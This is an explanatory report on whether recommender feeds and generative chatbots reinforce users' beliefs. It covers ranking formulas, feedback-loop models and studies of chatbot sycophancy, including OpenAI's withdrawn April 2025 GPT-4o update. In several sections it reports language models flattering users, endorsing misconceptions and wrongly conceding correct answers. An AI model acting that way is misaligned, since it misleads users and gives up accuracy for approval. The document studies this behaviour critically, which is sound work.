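# Generated and Recommended Content as Causes of Belief Reinforcement

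## What is the difference between selecting content and generating it?

A recommender system ranks existing items, such as videos, posts or articles, and shows each user the ones it predicts that user will respond to. The main feeds of YouTube, TikTok and X work this way. A generative system produces new text, images or video on request. The most familiar examples are chatbots such as ChatGPT, which run on large language models, programs trained on enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next. Both kinds of system can use data about a user to adapt their output, which is called personalization, and so both can give people more content that matches what they already think. Scholars have worried about this effect in recommender systems for about twenty-five years, but in generative systems for only a few.

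Suppose a woman suspects that the flu vaccine is unsafe. If asked how likely that is, she might say 60%. One evening she watches a few clips on the subject in a video app, then raises the same worry with a chatbot.

### What the video app does

The app chooses from a set of existing items called the candidate pool. The pool is too large to examine closely each time she opens the app, so a quick model narrows it first. The Morning Paper's *Deep neural networks for YouTube recommendations* (2016), a summary of a paper by Google engineers, describes one model that cuts millions of videos to a few hundred and another that scores those that remain. TikTok's pool includes only videos that have passed its moderation. She can therefore see a clip only if somebody has already made it and the platform has allowed it.

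Next comes a prediction of engagement, meaning measured responses such as clicks, viewing time and likes. X (2026), which publishes code for its "For You" feed, lists fifteen predictions for every post, among them the chance that the user will like it, share it, linger on it, block its author or report it. The software multiplies each chance by a weight and adds up the results:

score = Σ (weight × probability of the action)

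Likes and shares carry positive weights, while blocks and reports carry negative ones. Suppose a like counts 1, a share 2 and a report −10, and the model predicts that a nurse's video about the vaccine's common side effects has a 5% chance of a like, 1% of a share and 0.1% of a report. Its score is 0.05 + 0.02 − 0.01 = 0.06. For a video by a man who blames the vaccine for his illness, the predicted chances are 8%, 4% and 0.4%, so it scores 0.08 + 0.08 − 0.04 = 0.12 and ranks higher. The score has no term for accuracy, so the ranking reflects accuracy only to the extent that viewers' reactions do.

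Finally, the app sorts the candidates by score and adjusts the results. TikTok replaces top-ranked videos that are too similar to each other, and X lowers the scores of posts by authors who keep reappearing. These adjustments add variety, but not necessarily variety of opinion. TikTok's example is two videos with the same sound, and a filter like that could easily let through videos of ten people making the same claim about vaccines.

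What a recommender system selects depends largely on which user response its engineers choose to predict. YouTube's engineers ranked videos by expected watch time because ranking by clicks had favoured "clickbait", which people open and then abandon. YouTube now also surveys viewers about their satisfaction.

### What the chatbot does

A chatbot generates its reply one fragment of text at a time instead of ranking a list of finished answers. It uses the conversation so far to compute a probability for each possible next fragment, picks one, adds it to the conversation and repeats until the reply is complete.

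Those probabilities come from two rounds of training. In the first, as OpenAI explains, the model learns to predict the next word in large amounts of internet text. The second narrows its behaviour, partly through human feedback. People compare candidate answers, and the developers adjust the model toward the answers those people prefer. OpenAI's *What is ChatGPT?*, a help page from the product's early days, describes this method and also warns that outputs may be untruthful.

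Both rounds of training can lead a model to agree with its user. Oleg Urminsky of the University of Chicago, interviewed in Chicago Booth Review's *Should AI Disagree with You?* (2026), points out that different questions draw on different parts of the training text. "Why is the flu vaccine dangerous?" tends to draw on one kind of page and "How well does the flu vaccine work?" on another, so the likely continuations differ even before people rate the model's answers. Raters can then reinforce agreement, because people often like to hear that they are right. Researchers use the term sycophancy for a model's tendency to agree with, validate or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy.

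### What each can observe, and what each can return

The video app has a record of the user's behaviour. TikTok lists videos watched, finished, liked and skipped, accounts followed, language, region and type of device. Users never state much of this outright. *When 'For You' Isn't for You*, a study of how much control TikTok's users have, notes that the feed starts from implicit signals such as how long someone watches a video. The list does not include beliefs. If the woman watches the sick man's video to the end, she may agree with him, pity him, or want to send it to her sister as an example of nonsense.

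A user tells a chatbot that she thinks the vaccine is unsafe, that a cousin was ill for a week after getting it, and that her doctor dismissed the story. The chatbot now has her belief, her reason for it and her grievance. It may also have what she wrote about the vaccine last month. According to OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*, ChatGPT has drawn on all of a user's past conversations since April 2025, unless the user switches that off.

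The recommender does have one advantage over a chatbot that works only from her conversations. YouTube compares her viewing habits with those of similar viewers, so it can infer possible interests she has never expressed.

Recommenders and chatbots differ more sharply in what they return. *A Survey on Generative Recommendation* (Hou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes the conventional recommender's task as picking the top *k* items from a candidate set, where *k* is the number the screen needs. If nobody has filmed a video about an illness like the cousin's, the app can only return the closest existing video. The chatbot can write three paragraphs about the cousin. It might tell the woman that her suspicion is reasonable, or explain why a week of illness in flu season is weak evidence against a vaccine, a rebuttal that no existing video supplies. Generation widens the range of possible replies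 both for and against her suspicion, and whether a given reply agrees with her depends on how developers trained the model and how she phrased the question.

### What counts as belief reinforcement

Belief reinforcement happens when a person becomes more certain of a view they already held or adopts a more extreme version of it. The woman's belief would be reinforced if she went from 60% sure to 80% sure, or if she went from thinking "it has more side effects than they admit" to the more extreme "it harms most people who take it".

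Narrow exposure is different because it concerns what reaches her screen. She could watch only anti-vaccine clips for a week and finish at 60%, or see a single one and jump to 80%. Two popular terms describe narrow exposure. A filter bubble is a narrowed range of content caused by an algorithm's personalization. An echo chamber is a setting in which a person mostly meets views like their own, whatever the cause. *A survey on the impact of AI-based recommenders on human behaviours* (Pappalardo, Ferragina and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 144 articles and found the two terms often used interchangeably. It defines an echo chamber as an environment "reinforcing opinions or item choices within a group", which makes the effect part of the definition of the cause. Testing whether narrow exposure changes minds requires defining the exposure separately from its effect.

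Polarization happens when two or more people who start on opposite sides of an issue move further apart, as when the woman grows surer that the vaccine is unsafe while her doctor grows surer that it is safe. Reinforcement on both sides produces polarization, but if her belief hardens while the doctor's softens by the same amount, the distance between them stays the same. Pappalardo and colleagues count at least twelve definitions of polarization in use.

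Radicalization is movement toward extremist beliefs or support for extremist action. The woman can become completely certain about the flu vaccine without coming to favour attacks on clinics. Radicalization can also occur without reinforcement, when someone with no prior opinion adopts an extremist one. This term, too, is ambiguous in the research, since Pappalardo and colleagues apply "radicalisation" both to people who move toward an extreme and to recommended items that do.

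The last confusion, and the easiest to miss, is between reinforcement and a general shift, in which a system may push all its users the same way, whatever they thought beforehand. Suppose belief that the vaccine is unsafe is measured from 0 to 100, and the woman starts at 60 and her doctor at 10. If a month of use moves them to 70 and 5, the system has strengthened the view each already held. If it moves them to 70 and 20, the system has made both of them more doubtful about the vaccine, which weakens the doctor's original view. The woman moves from 60 to 70 in both cases, so researchers who recruit only doubters cannot tell reinforcement from a general shift.

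### Where the worry began

In *Republic.com* (2001), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein described the worry about echo chambers. He pictured citizens using the internet to assemble a personal newspaper and skip whatever they dislike, and he warned that like-minded people who talk mostly to one another tend to become more extreme. In his account, readers do most of the choosing. The activist Eli Pariser focused instead on choices made by software. In *The Filter Bubble* (2011), he argued that companies such as Google and Facebook were tailoring results to each person without being asked, so people could not know what they were missing.

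Tufekci (2018), in a New York Times opinion piece titled *YouTube, the Great Radicalizer*, argued that YouTube recommends increasingly extreme videos. After she watched Donald Trump rallies for an article, YouTube began to play white supremacist rants. When she watched Hillary Clinton and Bernie Sanders videos on a new account, the recommendations drifted to left-wing conspiracy theories, and videos about jogging led to videos about ultramarathons. She also cited a Wall Street Journal investigation in which searches for the flu vaccine brought up anti-vaccination conspiracy videos. She argued that this happens because YouTube sells attention and more extreme material keeps people watching. Her evidence was thin, which she half conceded when she wrote that "good data is hard to come by". She described what YouTube recommended but did not measure what viewers came to believe.

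All three writers were discussing existing material. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) argue that chatbots differ in kind from search engines and social feeds. The user's habits filter existing information in search engines and feeds, they write, whereas language models "generate content on demand". They support the argument with a mathematical model and an experiment using a number-guessing game.

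This correctly describes how the systems work, but how much the difference matters for belief is less clear, because the pools of existing content are so large. YouTube has billions of videos, and people have surely already made some about a worry as common as the woman's. The difference should grow as a belief becomes more private. Someone convinced they have personally found a code in vaccine batch numbers will find no video about it, but a chatbot can discuss it with them for hours.

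### Systems that mix the two

Many products both select and generate content, so it helps to check whether the item on the screen existed before the user arrived.

| System | What it works from | What it returns | Did the item already exist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary video feed | Viewing, likes, skips | Videos from the pool | Yes |
| Most "generative recommenders" | Viewing, likes, skips | Videos from the pool | Yes |
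| Feed steered by written requests | Viewing plus typed instructions | Videos or posts from the pool | Yes |
| Feed of AI-made videos that other people uploaded | Viewing, likes, skips | Videos from the pool | Yes |
| AI answer built on search results | A typed question | A new summary of existing pages | The pages did, the summary did not |
| Chatbot without search | The conversation, sometimes past ones | New text | No |
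| Feed that makes a video for the viewer | Viewing, likes, skips | New video | No |

The term "generative recommender" can mislead readers of the technical literature, because such a system may only select existing content. *PLUM* (He, Heldt and colleagues, 2025) describes one that YouTube uses in production. The engineers give each video a short string of codes that summarizes its content, then train a language model on those codes together with people's watch histories. The model generates the codes of the video a user is likely to choose next, and the software looks up the matching video, which somebody has already uploaded. Fewer than 5% of the generated strings match no video. Hou and colleagues use "generative recommendation" more broadly, for any use of a generative model at any stage, from inventing training data to creating new items, so the label alone doesn't show whether a system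 selects content or generates it.

A feed that takes written requests resembles a chatbot only in its input. A user might type "less about vaccines, more about gardening" and reveal a good deal about herself, but the feed still selects from videos other people made.

AI answers built on search results most clearly combine selection and generation. The search engine selects pages and the model writes a summary, which most such products now place above the links. The two steps can have opposing effects. Urminsky describes an early version of Microsoft's Bing that sometimes broadened the selection by generating a less slanted query before searching, so that "Why is nuclear energy dangerous?" became a query about risks and benefits.

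Feeds that generate video for a particular viewer are already in use outside the laboratory, at least for advertising. *Recommendation as Generation* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes one built at Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company with over 400 million daily users. As at YouTube, a model predicts codes for what the user would like, here with separate codes for subject and style. A second model turns the codes into a shot-by-shot script, and a set of AI agents then produces the pictures, sound and effects. To save money, the system stores finished videos by code and reuses them, so two viewers with the same predicted tastes could presumably get the same advert. In live tests, it raised advertising revenue by up to 1.87% over the company's existing generative recommender, which selects from a pool of ready-made videos. The revenue figure doesn't show whether the videos affected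 viewers' opinions.

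## How does a recommender's feedback loop work?

A recommender changes its ranking as the user reacts to it. Suppose the woman who is suspicious of the flu vaccine watches the sick man's video to the end. The app records her viewing time, raises its estimate of how likely she is to watch similar videos, and puts more of them near the top of her feed the next time she opens it. If she watches those too, the estimate rises again, and all of this can happen without her opinion changing.

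The videos may also change her. If each one makes her slightly more interested in the subject, she becomes more likely to watch the next, and the app is then estimating an interest that its own recommendations are changing. *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) presents a mathematical model that separates the change in the user from the change in the feed.

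### A model of one user

In the model, μ_t(a) is a number for the user's interest in item *a* at step *t*, where an item can be a single video or a whole category. At every step the recommender shows a few items, and the user clicks on each one with a probability that depends on her interest in it:

chance of a click = 1 / (1 + e^(−μ_t(a)))

An interest of 0 gives a 50% chance, 0.2 gives 55% and 2 gives 88%. Her response then moves the interest itself:

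μ_{t+1}(a) = μ_t(a) + δ(a) if she clicks

μ_{t+1}(a) = μ_t(a) − δ(a) if she sees the item and does not click

Here δ(a) is a fixed step size for that item. With δ = 0.01, one click raises an interest from 0.20 to 0.21 and the chance of the next click from 55.0% to 55.2%. The recommender never observes μ directly, so it keeps an estimate, θ_t, which it updates from the clicks and uses to choose the next items.

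Jiang and colleagues call the user's interests "degenerate" if their distance from where they began can grow without limit:

distance = √( Σ (μ_t(a) − μ_0(a))² )

To study the user alone, they imagine a recommender that shows a single item forever. It makes no choices, so any change comes from the user's reaction to repetition. They prove that interest moves to one extreme or the other if strong interest tends to grow, strong dislike tends to deepen, and no single step exceeds some fixed size. They call this effect an "echo chamber" and use "filter bubble" for a system's selection of limited content. Since "echo chamber" more often describes a person's surroundings, "drift" is a clearer name for what happens to the user, and "narrowing" for what happens to the feed.

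The simulations show that a user's interests can drift even when the feed doesn't narrow. Jiang and colleagues ran five recommenders for 5,000 steps, each showing five items at a time from a pool of 100. One picked items at random, so its feed never narrowed, but the user's interests still drifted slowly. The other four soon narrowed to five items. Of these, a recommender with perfect knowledge of the user's current interests produced faster drift than two standard learning algorithms that had to discover them by trial and error. The fastest drift came from a recommender that ignored current interests and always showed the items with the largest step size.

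### Random items and new items

Engineers often make a recommender show some items at random, a practice called exploration. Jiang and colleagues found that a small amount of exploration can speed up the loop rather than slow it. When they added a little random noise to the scores of the recommender with perfect knowledge, drift sped up, because the noise brought up items whose appeal could grow faster than that of the original favourites. Drift slowed again as they added more noise.

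New items help for a different reason. A fixed pool forces the recommender to repeat items. A recommender that fills five places at each of 10,000 steps shows items 50,000 times, an average of 500 times each in a pool of 100. If five new items arrive at every step, the pool grows to 50,100 and the average falls to about one. In the simulations, growth at that rate stopped the drift under the random recommender and both learning algorithms, but not under the two recommenders with perfect knowledge, which kept choosing the same items however many new ones arrived.

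Whether this remedy works for a subject like vaccines depends on what counts as new. The model treats items as independent, so ten new videos making the same claim count as ten unrelated items, though a viewer would presumably experience them as repetition. In *When Algorithms Mirror Minds*, Tang, Huang and Sang (2025) varied the number of items and the number of categories separately in a simulation with many users. Increasing either kept recommendations more varied and reduced polarization, but adding only items made users more similar to those whose tastes were closest to theirs, while adding categories made them less similar. The difference between adding items and adding categories matters more when software can generate new items on demand.

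### An illustration with two topics

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose a user's taste splits 55/45 between topic A and topic B. Let *x* be the share that belongs to A, so it starts at 0.55. De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026), in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*, use a simpler rule than Jiang's for how taste moves:

new x = (1 − α) × old x + α × r

Here *r* is 1 if the recommender shows an item about A and 0 if it shows one about B, and α sets how far a single item moves the user's taste toward its topic. Let α be 0.1.

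A ranker that always shows the user's current favourite shows A in every round. After one round *x* is 0.9 × 0.55 + 0.1 = 0.595, and after two it is 0.636. The user's taste for A reaches 84% after ten rounds and 98% after thirty. The feed narrows to 100% A in the first round, when her taste for A is only 55%, while her taste drifts towards A over many rounds.

If the ranker shows a random item a tenth of the time, and half of the random items are about A, then A fills 95% of the places for as long as it remains the favourite. The user's taste for A then averages about 81% after ten rounds and 93% after thirty, and levels off near 95%. Random items slow the drift and stop it short of the extreme, but they can also reverse it. There is a 5% chance that the first item is about B, in which case *x* falls to 0.495, B becomes the favourite, and the ranker starts shifting her taste toward B.

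De Pasquale and colleagues simulated 100 users under this rule and found that more random content reduced both polarization and engagement, so a company that sells attention would have less to sell if it showed more varied content. They assumed that people engage only with what they agree with, but concede that people also click on things that enrage them.

### When one person's clicks change another's feed

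A popularity ranking can spread the loop across many users. D'Ignazi, Kaltenbrunner and colleagues (2025), in *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization*, modelled such a ranking and then tested it on people. Every person and every news article in the model has a political stance, from −2 for the extreme left to 2 for the extreme right. The chance that a person clicks on an article is proportional to

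β^(N − rank) × C(article's stance, person's stance)

where *N* is the number of articles, β measures the advantage of a higher position, and *C* is the tendency of people with one stance to choose articles with another.

A person who clicks on an article may also like or share it. A click alone adds 1 point to the article's popularity, and a click followed by a like or share adds 1 + η, where η is the extra weight for active engagement. At η = 100, one person who shares an article counts for as much as 101 who only read it. Clicks from a different political camp count for only 1 − λ as much, where λ sets the degree of personalization. At λ = 1, the left, centre and right each have their own ranking, unaffected by the other camps.

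D'Ignazi and colleagues first measured how 432 Americans behaved when shown randomly ranked lists of ten articles on vaccination, immigration, climate change and gender policies. Moving an article up one place raised its chance of a click by about 9%, so the top article was roughly twice as likely to be clicked as the bottom one. People favoured articles that matched their own stance. About half of the people with views at either extreme liked or shared what they had opened, compared with 30–40% of everyone else. A ranking that promotes articles with more likes and shares therefore gives people with extreme views extra influence over what others see.

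The researchers then let 1,534 people use rankings that changed with each click. Some people's rankings had no engagement rewards or personalization (η and λ both at 0), while others' had both (η at 100 and λ at 1). With both, left- and right-leaning participants clicked about 20% more on extreme articles from their own side, mostly in place of centrist ones. Extreme-right articles had an average position of 7.7 out of 10 in the shared rankings, but 3.2 in the rankings for right-leaning participants.

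The experiment changed both settings together, so it can't separate their effects, though the simulations suggest that personalization contributes more to polarization in clicking. The experiment also measured narrowing but not drift, since each participant chose only one article per topic and the model holds everyone's stance fixed. Later participants clicked differently because earlier participants' clicks had rearranged the list. Field experiments on real feeds are needed to test whether months of using such a list would change people's opinions.

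### Language models as stand-in users

Following real people through many rounds of a feedback loop is difficult and expensive, so some researchers simulate users with language models. *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to compare two generative recommenders with two traditional ones. Like YouTube's system, the generative recommenders select existing items by generating their codes.

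Yang and colleagues had a small language model simulate about 4,900 buyers of office products and 19,400 buyers of toys on Amazon, based on their purchase and review histories. In each of 15 cycles, the recommender showed each simulated buyer five products, the buyer picked one, and the researchers retrained the recommender on everyone's choices. Every five cycles, the language model revised each buyer's profile, so simulated tastes could shift.

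The researchers measured the range of categories each buyer saw, the share of the catalogue that reached anyone, how much different buyers' lists overlapped, and how concentrated exposure was on a few products. The range of categories shrank in most cases, but generally more slowly under the generative recommenders. The final figures for overlap and concentration are less consistent. An overlap of 0.11 means that two lists of five have one product in common. Concentration runs from 0, when every product gets equal exposure, to nearly 1, when a few products get almost all of it.

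| Recommender | Type | Overlap, office products | Overlap, toys | Concentration, toys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SASRec | Traditional | 0.223 | 0.050 | 0.907 |
| Mamba4Rec | Traditional | 0.138 | 0.037 | 0.760 |
| TIGER | Generative | 0.108 | 0.014 | 0.970 |
| OneRec | Generative | 0.064 | 0.057 | 0.916 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that generative recommenders are generally less prone to narrowing than traditional ones. Their results for office products support this, but on toys OneRec ended with the highest overlap of the four recommenders, and both generative recommenders concentrated exposure more than either traditional one. The generated codes also narrowed. TIGER's first code selects a broad family of products, and for office products the ten most common first codes rose from 27% to 87% of its recommendations.

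The simulated buyers are the weakest part of the design. Yang and colleagues did not calibrate them against real buyers' behaviour, and they ran each set-up only once. Every simulated buyer also had to pick one of the five products in every cycle, so none could lose interest and leave. Language models can also distort simulated users in less obvious ways. *A Behavioral Trait Leaks into Preferences* (2026) reports that a trait meant to control only how long a simulated user browses also affected what the user preferred. Comparing simulations with live trials can catch such errors, and *Beyond Offline A/B Testing* (2026) does this with 55 real experiments on food recommendations.

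Most simulations update opinions by a mathematical rule. *Polarization Dynamics under Algorithmic Recommendations in LLM-based Online Social Networks* (2026) points out that this leaves out the influence of what people say to each other, so language models are still worth trying. The drawback is that how easily the simulated users change their opinions then depends on the model's training and prompt, which makes it much harder to inspect than in a formula.

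### How easily do people change?

Any model of drift has to assume how easily people change, and that assumption largely determines the result. If α in the two-topic illustration is 0.001 instead of 0.1, thirty rounds of showing only A move the user's taste from 55% to only 56%, although the feed is just as narrow. If α stays at 0.1 but an equally strong force pulls the user back toward her original taste, she settles at 77.5%, however long the ranker keeps showing A.

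The model of Jiang and colleagues is just as sensitive. They also analyse a simpler version in which interest follows a straight-line rule:

μ_{t+1} = (1 + k) × μ_t + b

If *b* is 0 and interest starts at 0.2, it passes 23 after fifty steps when *k* is 0.1 and falls to about 0.001 when *k* is −0.1. In their main simulation, the step size δ can also be negative, in which case a click lowers interest, as when someone tires of a song. They state that interest in every item goes to infinity, but their rule produces a steady runaway only when δ is positive. When δ is negative, an interested user clicks often and each click lowers her interest, so it keeps falling back toward zero.

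In *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models*, Curmei, Haupt and colleagues (2022) object that unlimited interest in one kind of content is implausible. This objection is weak on its own, because Jiang and colleagues show that their results also hold on a bounded scale, where interest approaches a limit instead of growing forever. More seriously, Curmei and colleagues show that psychology supports several rules for how preferences change, and that these rules lead to different outcomes. Under "mere exposure", people come to like what they see often, so a ranker can shift their taste toward whatever it shows repeatedly. Under "hedonic adaptation", satisfaction returns to a personal baseline whatever the ranker shows.

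Experiments support both. In one that Curmei and colleagues cite, each additional viewing of a product image raised its rating by about 0.2 points on a seven-point scale. In another, three 15-second looks at a painting lowered people's happiness with it by about 12 points out of 100. We can learn little from either finding about beliefs on vaccines, which may depend more on trust in doctors or a cousin's illness than on repetition.

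In some models, users can resist the influence of recommendations. In *Socially-Aware Recommender Systems Mitigate Opinion Clusterization* (2026), each person's existing prejudice continues to influence their opinion alongside recommendations and friends. Davidson and Ye (2025), in *Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System*, found in simulations that for many stances, content did not change opinions at all, and that some starting distributions of opinion polarized more readily than others. Choosing between such models requires data on how people's views change, which clicks don't measure directly. Jiang and colleagues list this among their model's limitations, since a user's interests are hidden and anyone applying the model needs a separate way to measure them.

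## How does a chatbot's feedback loop work?

A user's messages to a chatbot can affect its later replies to her on three timescales. Within a conversation, her messages become part of the text the model continues. Across conversations, a chatbot with stored memory can use what she wrote weeks earlier. Over a longer period, developers can use her chats and ratings, pooled with those of many other people, to help train the next version of the model.

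### Within one conversation

Suppose the chatbot responds to the woman's story about her cousin by calling the timing suspicious. That remark becomes part of the conversation, so the model computes its next reply from both her suspicion and its own agreement. The text it works from grows while the model stays the same. A correction would also remain in the text, so whether the loop strengthens or weakens her belief depends largely on how readily the model agrees.

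Early chatbots agreed with users very readily. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Adding a hesitant wrong guess to factual questions cut accuracy by up to 27%. When asked "Are you sure?" after correct answers, one assistant, Claude 1.3, wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. The assistants commented more positively on a piece of writing if the user claimed to like it. When the user credited a famous poem to the wrong poet, they often repeated the error, although they could name the right poet when asked.

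### Why does training produce sycophancy?

Developers who train a chatbot on human feedback usually first train a second model, the preference model, to predict which reply raters would choose and to give any reply a score. They then adjust the chatbot to make high-scoring replies more likely. If the raters prefer replies that agree with the user, those replies will score higher.

To find out what raters reward, Sharma and colleagues took 15,000 pairs of replies that people had compared for Anthropic. They had GPT-4 label each pair on 23 features, such as which reply was more truthful, and fitted this formula:

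P(rater prefers A to B) = σ(Σ α_i φ_i)

Here φ_i is 1 if reply A has more of feature *i*, −1 if B does and 0 if neither does. The weight α_i measures how much raters care about the feature, and σ turns the weighted sum into a probability. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of a rater's choice, although no single feature changed the probability by more than about 6%. Raters also rewarded truthfulness, which conflicts with agreement only when the user is wrong.

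The researchers wrote prompts around 266 misconceptions. The preference model used to train Claude 2 rated a persuasive reply endorsing the misconception above a correction without an explanation 95% of the time. It usually rated a correction with an explanation above the endorsement, but for the hardest misconceptions it rated the endorsement higher 45% of the time. The researchers had picked each endorsement as the best of 4,096 attempts, which gave the endorsements an advantage. Human feedback is not the only cause of sycophancy. Claude 2 was already sycophantic before its reinforcement learning began, and choosing replies with the preference model made some forms of sycophancy less common.

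A recent retest suggests that raters' preference for agreement is weak and often justified. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three sets of human ratings: one from crowdworkers (HH-RLHF, the source of the pairs that Sharma and colleagues used), one from visitors to a public website (Chatbot Arena) and one from annotators in five countries (Community Alignment).

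| Ratings | Preferred reply agreed more | Equally | Less | Gap (more minus less) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

The gap was often largest when the user was right. When the user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena but −2.3 in Community Alignment, so the incentive to agree depends on who rates the responses and what the developers ask of them. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train models on these ratings. They warn that when data contains many valid claims, agreement could be rewarded for good reasons and a model could still learn to agree in general.

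Developers also use language models as raters, and these can introduce sycophancy too. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a model to write grading criteria for "social harmony", it wrote an instruction to "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers trained a small Llama model on criteria for 20 such values, chosen as likely to cause trouble. The Llama model agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of tests, compared with 36.9% after training on criteria that favoured the opposite values.

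### How often do models agree when they shouldn't?

Counting how often a chatbot agrees with opinions can be a misleading measure of how much it echoes its users. Nehring, Gabryszak and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models are Echo Chambers*, gave five early chatbots 333 opinions adapted from tweets and found that they agreed about three times as often as they disagreed. But a chatbot that agrees with a tweet about the dangers of climate change may do so whatever its user thinks. Even changing an answer after hearing the user's view can be reasonable, because the view may be evidence. To allow for this, researchers cited by Batista and Griffiths compared models with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for how far evidence should change a belief, and found that the models moved too far toward the user's view.

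Bhattacharjee and colleagues instead count only inappropriate agreement, meaning a failure to challenge a claim that needs correcting. They wrote 3,298 messages to provoke it and sent them to 14 models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude 4.6 Opus. The rate ranged from 0.18% for the best model to 47.88% for the worst. Ordinary conversations probably contain less inappropriate agreement than this stress test, but the models differ too much for "sycophantic" to describe chatbots well as a group.

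The rate also depended on whether the user seemed open to disagreement. Averaged over the 14 models, it was 14.0% when the message signalled that she was and 34.2% when it signalled that she wasn't, so the models were less likely to correct users who seemed unwilling to hear disagreement.

### From one conversation to the next

Memory could make sycophancy worse by giving the model more information about what the user would like to hear. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 38 American students, who used a chatbot for their everyday questions for two weeks and sent about 90 messages each. The researchers then asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts, adapted from Reddit posts in which readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong. A reply counted as sycophantic only if it gave no hint that the user was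 at fault.

The models answered with no context, with a student's full conversation history, or with a short memory profile summarized from that history. The changes below are in percentage points.

| Model | Sycophantic with no context | Change with full history | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
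| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | Not significant |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | Not significant | Not significant |

The large effect of profiles may come partly from an instruction in the same prompt that told the model to personalize its answer. Some of the effect of full histories also didn't depend on what they contained about the student. Unrelated conversations raised sycophancy by 5 points in GPT 4.1 Mini, 9 in Gemini and 15 in Llama.

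Bhattacharjee and colleagues separated these influences more clearly, though their users were invented. A profile that matched the user raised inappropriate agreement by 7 points on average, while another person's profile made little difference and a long conversation about science and mathematics lowered it slightly. The matching profile raised inappropriate agreement in all 14 models, by between 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. The increase was smaller when a long conversation came between the profile and the question.

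Memory can also change how a chatbot explains politics. Jain and colleagues had the students rate, from 1 to 4, how closely explanations of policy matched their own views. Adding a student's history made no difference on average. But when the model could infer the student's politics very accurately, the match was a quarter to half a point closer than when it could infer nothing.

Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025), in *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, looked for the same effect in ChatGPT. They gave it four statements typical of a Republican or a Democrat, on guns, abortion, diversity programmes and vaccination, without naming a party. They put these either in its memory or in "custom instructions", a box where users describe themselves, and then asked eight questions on other subjects in new chats. When asked for three ways to improve America, ChatGPT suggested securing the border to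 the "Republican" with custom instructions and clean energy to the "Democrat". Its choice of news stories and scientific developments showed no political pattern.

This evidence is thin, because Karadal and Keküllüoğlu asked most questions only once per set-up and ChatGPT's answers vary at random. They also measured word overlap, the share of the distinct words in two answers that appeared in both. The two sets of "Republican" answers, one using ChatGPT's memory and the other using custom instructions, scored 0.23. The "Republican" and "Democratic" answers using memory scored 0.24, so by this measure the two "Republican" sets were no more alike than answers for opposite parties. The evidence for personalization therefore depends on the researchers' own reading of the answers.

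ChatGPT answered the persona's worries about vaccination with strong counter-arguments and saved nothing to memory in ten attempts. It stored the concern only when the researchers explicitly told it to. A chatbot can therefore argue against a belief in one conversation and still carry it into the next as a fact about the user.

### From one model to the next

In April 2025, OpenAI released and then withdrew an update that shows how users' approval can change a model for everyone. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on several reward signals at once, including correctness, safety and whether users like the replies. The update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own,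 but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An example with invented numbers shows how a small change in weighting can have this effect. Suppose a reply that corrects the woman about her cousin scores 0.9 for quality and 0.5 for user approval, while a reply that agrees with her scores 0.7 and 0.9. If approval has weight *w* and quality has weight 1 − *w*, then:

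reward for correcting her = 0.9 − 0.4*w*

reward for agreeing with her = 0.7 + 0.2*w*

The correction scores higher when *w* is below one third. Above that, training favours agreement, even though the replies and the users' tastes are the same.

OpenAI's checks before release missed the problem. The update did well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because users had reacted positively. Those reactions were much the same kind of evidence that had probably helped cause the problem.

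OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o on Thursday, 24 April 2025, and finished the next day. By Sunday, it could see that the model was flattering users, validating their doubts, fuelling anger and encouraging impulsive acts. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions that precede every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It later promised to test for sycophancy and to block releases because of behavioural problems.

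OpenAI called its diagnosis an early assessment, and it published no figures separating the effect of the thumbs-up and thumbs-down signal from the effects of the other changes. It reported that information stored in memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but said it had no evidence that memory generally had this effect.

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tests the effects of training for approval more directly, in a controlled experiment. Two small open models, Qwen and Llama, wrote sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. GPT-4o mini, playing audience members, chose between pairs of messages, and the researchers trained each model on the winning messages. In one version of the training, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments.

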